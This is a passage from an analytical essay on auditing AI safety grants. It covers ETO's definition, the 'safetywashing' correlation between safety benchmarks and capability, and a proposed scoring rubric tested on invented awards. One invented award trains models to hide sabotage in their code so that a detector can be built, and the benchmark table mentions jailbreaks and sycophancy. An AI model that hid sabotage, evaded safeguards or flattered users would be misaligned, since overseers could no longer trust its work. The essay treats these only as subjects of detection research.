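A grant's topic is harder to fake than its vocabulary because the team has to work on that topic. However, many topics include both safety research and ordinary product development, and the mix can change, as it did for training on human preferences.

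Classifying papers by their stated purpose can work well when their authors had nothing to gain from the label. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, collected 2,783 candidate papers and kept 383 after screening. They dropped some papers because the stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. If a grant depended on the same test, applicants could pass it with one sentence.

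A route is more demanding because it has to connect the planned work to a harm. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) proves that rewarding real improvement, and not just better-looking features, requires solving a causal problem. For a funder, that problem is working out which research results would reduce risk.

A language model can write a plausible account of how a project bears on catastrophic risk, so the account alone doesn't show that the project is relevant. Relevance is harder to fake when the applicant has to commit to a particular experiment that could fail and that the funder can later look for in the project's papers.

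### What ETO counts as safety research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) defines safety research as work focused on making AI systems perform as intended in real use, with few harmful side effects. This definition mostly combines topic and purpose. ETO also publishes notes on applying it, and some of these would make good rules for a grant audit.

"Focused on" means safety has to be the main subject, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated article is not enough. This rule excludes a grant for faster image recognition with a promise of trustworthy AI in its last paragraph. The applicant would have to rewrite the abstract's description of the work itself to get around the rule.

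The subject must also be "directly and proximately" related to safe performance. ETO would probably exclude an article arguing that utilitarian ethics are better than rival theories, even if AI developers might use its conclusions. It would probably include an article on methods for making AI systems follow utilitarian values. The rule excludes distantly related work, but also some early theoretical work.

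General improvements in accuracy or efficiency usually don't count, although a more accurate system may also be more reliable. An article is less likely to qualify if it relies on benchmark gains to show its value. NSF's safety programme had a similar rule, which excluded proposals that would increase safety mainly as a side effect of better standard performance. This may be the most useful exclusion for a grant audit, because applicants can claim for almost any AI project that better performance makes systems safer.

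Even so, the definition covers a lot of work with little connection to catastrophe. Its list of topics includes noisy input data, unwanted bias, explainability, user training and AI systems that coordinate with people. A project that helps a warehouse robot work alongside people could qualify.

The definition also leaves out research that might matter for catastrophic risk. ETO usually excludes the use of AI against dangers that exist independently of it, such as its example of detecting computer intrusions. That rule sensibly separates making AI safe from using AI to make other things safe, but better intrusion detection could also limit a large AI-assisted cyberattack. Side effects have to follow directly from what a deployed system does, so a study of how widespread AI might destabilise governments wouldn't count. Research agendas are usually excluded, and public policy research is less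 likely to qualify.

An auditor can't find all catastrophic-risk research by narrowing ETO's safety category, because the category leaves some of that research out. ETO warns readers with longer-term concerns that its definition may not match the research they have in mind.

ETO excludes articles whose subject or relevance is unclear. This discourages vague claims, but a separate "unclear" label is fairer for short grant abstracts, because the applicant may not have had room to explain.

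ETO's classifier could be much easier to game than the written definition, because the classifier learned mostly from clues such as particular words and venues.

### Does a safety score follow capability?

To apply the rule against general accuracy gains, auditors need a way to tell a safety improvement from an ordinary one. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring the difference. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting general AI progress as safety progress. One of the three causes it names is "optimizing grant applications", in which researchers describe capability work as safety work to appeal to funders.

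They first collected scores for each model on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and medical knowledge. They put every benchmark on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. With *B* as the table of scaled scores and PC₁ as the weights, the capability score of model *i* is

capability*ᵢ* = (*B* · PC₁)*ᵢ*

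This one number captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value near 1 means the more capable models almost always score as safer, and a negative value means they tend to score as less safe. The researchers treated any correlation below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

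| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Recognising naturally difficult images | ImageNet-A | 0.98 |
| Social bias in ambiguous questions | BBQ Ambiguous | −0.37 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass safeguards | Three kinds of attack | −0.43 to −0.28 |
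| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.88 to −0.81 |

The ImageNet-A result comes from a separate set of image models, whose capability was measured by ordinary image-recognition accuracy. Scores on around half of all the safety benchmarks closely followed capability, so a developer could raise those scores just by training a larger model.

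Two tests of the same property can give very different results. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Among chat models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score is the squared calibration error plus a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A model can therefore improve its Brier score by becoming more accurate, without becoming better at judging its own confidence.

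These results describe benchmarks, so applying them to whole research fields is risky. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise systems that outperform them. Ren and colleagues criticised it partly because models' scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions used in the field, had a correlation of 0.78 with capability. But an oversight experiment can use GPQA to test whether a method helps people get reliable answers from a stronger model, which the model's own score doesn't measure.

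A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since one that assigned scores at random would also pass. Results near the 0.40 cut-off are also uncertain. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% interval from about zero to 0.7.

### What later tests found

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* how unstable such correlations can be in small samples. They ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In a sample of seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour tended to be worse at refusing harmful tasks (correlation −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was close to zero (+0.02). A quarter of random seven-model samples from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

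The scoring formula also mattered. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model judges whether another system's recorded actions were unsafe. A model that always answered "unsafe" would get an F1 score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. F1 combines precision and recall but gives no direct credit for recognising safe cases. Knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe cases, but only 0.16 with the share of safe cases recognised.

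In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) widened the comparison to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked the models quite differently, especially benchmarks for bias, refusal and detecting unsafe content. A word like "bias" can cover several unrelated problems, so these differences don't necessarily mean that the benchmarks are bad.

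They also tested whether some benchmarks were mislabeled. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may have failed to infer that the question can't be answered. Ren and colleagues had found a similar split within BBQ, where the version with enough information to answer had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

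Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model, tended to rank models similarly. A shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared safety or capability label did. An auditor could therefore conclude that two benchmarks measure similar things when they mainly share a format.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found that they measured three distinct abilities. A single underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation, compared with 77% for three. So an auditor may need to check separately whether each kind of safety correlates with capability.

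The correlation test suits finished projects better than proposals, because a proposal has no scores to show how its method changed safety and capability. Suppose a training method raises a model's truthfulness score by six points but also makes the model more capable. If the same increase in capability typically comes with a five-point gain in truthfulness in other models, only about one point is specific to the method.

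An auditor reviewing a proposal can check how the team plans to separate safety gains from capability gains. A good plan might compare the same model with and without the method, or include a control that improves capability alone. The auditor can also look up whether scores on the chosen benchmark are known to correlate with capability, though results from Llama 3-generation models may not hold for newer ones.

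### A graded rubric

The following rubric is new, and nobody has tested it on real awards. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) introduced its closest forerunner, "X-Risk Sheets", which are meant to help researchers analyse how their own safety papers bear on existential risk. In a grant audit, however, someone other than the applicant has to do the scoring.

| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 |
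|---|---|---|---|
| Harm addressed | None on the codebook's list | A listed harm that the reader has to infer | A listed harm that the planned work deals with directly |
| Mechanism | No explanation of how the results would reduce harm | An indirect or incomplete explanation | A clear account of how the results would prevent, detect or limit the harm |
| System studied | Reveals little about systems that could cause serious harm | A simpler stand-in for such systems | A system that could cause or enable the harm |
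| Planned evidence | No test of safety | A safety test whose scores may just follow capability | A test that separates safety from capability and could show that the method fails |

The fifth item is a deletion test. Before scoring, someone removes every sentence that only claims relevance or importance. They would cut "This work will help prevent catastrophic misuse of AI" but keep "We will measure whether the filter stops a model from giving instructions for making a toxin", because the second sentence describes work the team has to do. Coders then score the remaining text on the four items in the table.

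The award's grade is its lowest score on any item, where 2 means "direct", 1 means "partial" and 0 means "not relevant". If the text is too vague to score, the grade is "unclear". Using the lowest score stops an applicant from compensating for missing evidence with an alarming description of the harm. However, one coding mistake can change the grade. A weighted sum would be less sensitive to such mistakes, but to set the weights, the auditor would need to know how hard each item is to fake.

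Coders can also score the full text of a sample of awards to see how much the deleted sentences affect the scores. In the earlier relabelling example, added safety language raised the estimated share of relevant awards from 5% to 11%. If deletion removed 90% of that increase without hiding any relevant awards, the estimate would be about 5.6%.

Deletion won't catch an applicant who invents a whole set of safety experiments. The grade should stay provisional until the team has published its results, when the auditor can check whether it ran the experiments. A funder could also require more detail from the start. NSF returned proposals for its larger safety awards without review if they didn't include a plan for an experiment on a real system with machine-learning components.

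### Five invented awards

One grant funds a team to train car cameras to recognise pedestrians in fog and test them on foggy images. The mechanism is clear, since the car brakes for people it would otherwise have missed. But the harm it prevents is individual crashes, which are not on the list of catastrophic harms. The grant is therefore rated "not relevant" to catastrophic risk, even though it funds useful AI safety research.

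**Detecting deception in language models.** A team will train models to hide sabotage in the code they write, then build a detector that looks for signs of this in the models' internal activity. Using models of similar capability, it will compare the detector with a reviewer who reads only the code. The planned work directly addresses loss of control, so this award scores 2 on every item. If the only planned test were TruthfulQA, the evidence score would drop to 1, because TruthfulQA scores closely follow capability.

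In one grant, a team will train a chatbot to be more helpful, using people's choices between pairs of answers, and measure how often users prefer the new version. The abstract ends with the claim that better alignment will keep humanity in control of advanced AI. A generous coder might grade the award "partial" because of that sentence, but the rest of the abstract describes a more helpful chatbot and mentions neither a listed harm nor a mechanism for reducing one.

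Suppose a grant funds a team to prove that a neural network controlling a small power network can never issue a command that overloads a line. The proof would be strong evidence, but the test network is only a stand-in for a regional grid. Auditors would rate the award "partial" if the codebook counts the collapse of vital infrastructure as a catastrophe, and "not relevant" if it lists only biological and chemical attack, large cyberattacks and loss of control. NSF has funded similar work, including a project by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of South Carolina on guarantees for autonomous systems that learn.

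One award funds a biological-misuse evaluation. A team will give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a pathogen. Half the volunteers can use a language model and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Developers will use the difference in results to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards before release. This award is "direct", even though more capable models have more of the knowledge it tests for. In the WMDP results, more capable models were less safe, so an auditor who rejected every strong correlation with capability, positive or negative, would reject this kind of work.

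| Award | Harm | Mechanism | System | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision in fog | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Not relevant |
| Detecting deception | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Direct |
| Preference training, full text | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Partial |
| Preference training, after deletion | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Not relevant |
| Verified controllers, broad list of harms | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Partial |
| Misuse evaluation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Direct |

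A "direct" grade doesn't mean a project is good or even safe. The misuse evaluation could produce a guide to which models are most helpful for making weapons, so the auditor should flag such hazards separately.

### Safeguards around the rubric

The most useful safeguard is to randomly sample awards from every grade, read the complete project descriptions in their proposals and check how often the grade changes. Getting access is difficult but possible, as the study of AI-assisted writing in confidential proposals showed. The sample can't be tiny, because even if reviewers find no mislabelled awards among 60, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

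Random review can also deter false claims, but only if getting caught carries a penalty. Suppose an applicant gains *G* from a false label that nobody notices and loses *L* if a reviewer finds it. The applicant can expect to lose by cheating once the chance of review exceeds *G* / (*G* + *L*). A funder that reviews one award in ten would need a penalty at least nine times as large as the gain. That would be harsh for a researcher who had changed direction for good scientific reasons, and an outside auditor can't impose penalties. Random review is therefore more useful for measuring relabelling than for stopping it.

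The person who deletes the claims should not score the award, because they have seen what the applicant wants readers to believe. Two other people should score the remaining text independently, as with any expert coding.

Auditors should also report the result under several definitions. The next table compares the rubric's results with the likely results under ETO's definition and under the rules of NSF's safety programme.

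| Award | ETO's definition | NSF's safety programme | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision in fog | Yes | Probably | Not relevant |
| Detecting deception | Yes | Probably | Direct |
| Preference training | Probably | No | Not relevant |
| Verified controllers | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| Misuse evaluation | Probably | Probably not | Direct |

All five would count under ETO's definition and three under NSF's. Under the rubric, two count as direct and one as partial. NSF would probably reject the misuse evaluation because NSF's programme excluded research on securing systems against adversaries.

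The auditor should publish the codebook with worked examples, because readers need the rules to repeat the audit. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that people can often work out a secret rule by watching the decisions, and that secrecy favours insiders who already know how the system works. The auditor should, however, keep the list of awards chosen for full review secret, and ideally draw it only after applicants have submitted their final text.

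### Objections

Some researchers worry that narrow categories will disadvantage basic research. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that requiring a direct link between a project and a particular failure leaves out indirect ways of improving safety. For example, developers are more likely to include safety features that are cheaper, and better monitoring makes operators less likely to ignore warnings. A mathematician studying how neural networks generalise may be unable to name a harm the work would help prevent, though the results could matter in ten years.

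The "partial" grade covers some indirect work, but the mathematician would still get "not relevant". That is acceptable if the grade only describes what the abstract shows, but much less acceptable if a funder uses it to decide who gets money. Funders should keep a separate budget for basic research, because mathematicians who have to compete for the label will learn to write paragraphs about loss of control to get it.

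Rules that resist gaming can also be unfair to honest applicants. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) describes earlier research reporting that such rules can force even qualified people to spend effort on looking qualified, and that people who are better at gaming gain an unfair advantage. A large university with professional grant writers could describe a mechanism more convincingly than a small college. The funder can reduce this problem by asking for a short, standard plan and scoring the proposed test instead of the prose.

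Another objection is that experts disagree about which threats are real. Ren and colleagues list conflicting arguments about most of the fields they examined. Some people argue for defending models against attack because criminals will exploit any weakness, for example, while others call misuse a distraction because nobody will be able to control advanced AI. The researchers who counted safety papers at the leading conferences chose not to score relevance to existential risk, partly because even human judgements sometimes contradicted each other.

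Auditors can handle part of this disagreement by recording the type of harm each award addresses. A reader who doubts that AI will escape human control can then exclude the awards about that risk and keep the ones about biological attack. Disputes about mechanisms are harder to separate out, because experts who fear the same harm may disagree about whether a project would reduce it. Auditors can also have coders with different views score the same sample, and publish both totals. If the totals are far apart, the auditor should report the range rather than an average that neither group believes.

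Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh object to treating AI safety as mainly about existential risk. They argue that this can exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt existential risk to resist safety measures. Of the 383 papers they reviewed, the largest group was about noise and outliers in data, and many others were about monitoring or attacks on current systems.

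Their review shows that a lot of safety research has practical, near-term aims, but it is a poor guide to what share of the research does. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is the usual term for methods that cope with noisy data. They also stopped collecting papers on November 1, 2023, and left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on advanced AI appears.

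A plural view of safety is still legitimate, and an audit of catastrophic-risk relevance can accept it. The auditor can call the fog project AI safety research and report separately that it has little to do with catastrophe. It is misleading, though, for a funder to cite its total safety spending when asked about catastrophic risk, or for a critic to cite only the catastrophic-risk spending and claim that the funder spends almost nothing on safety.
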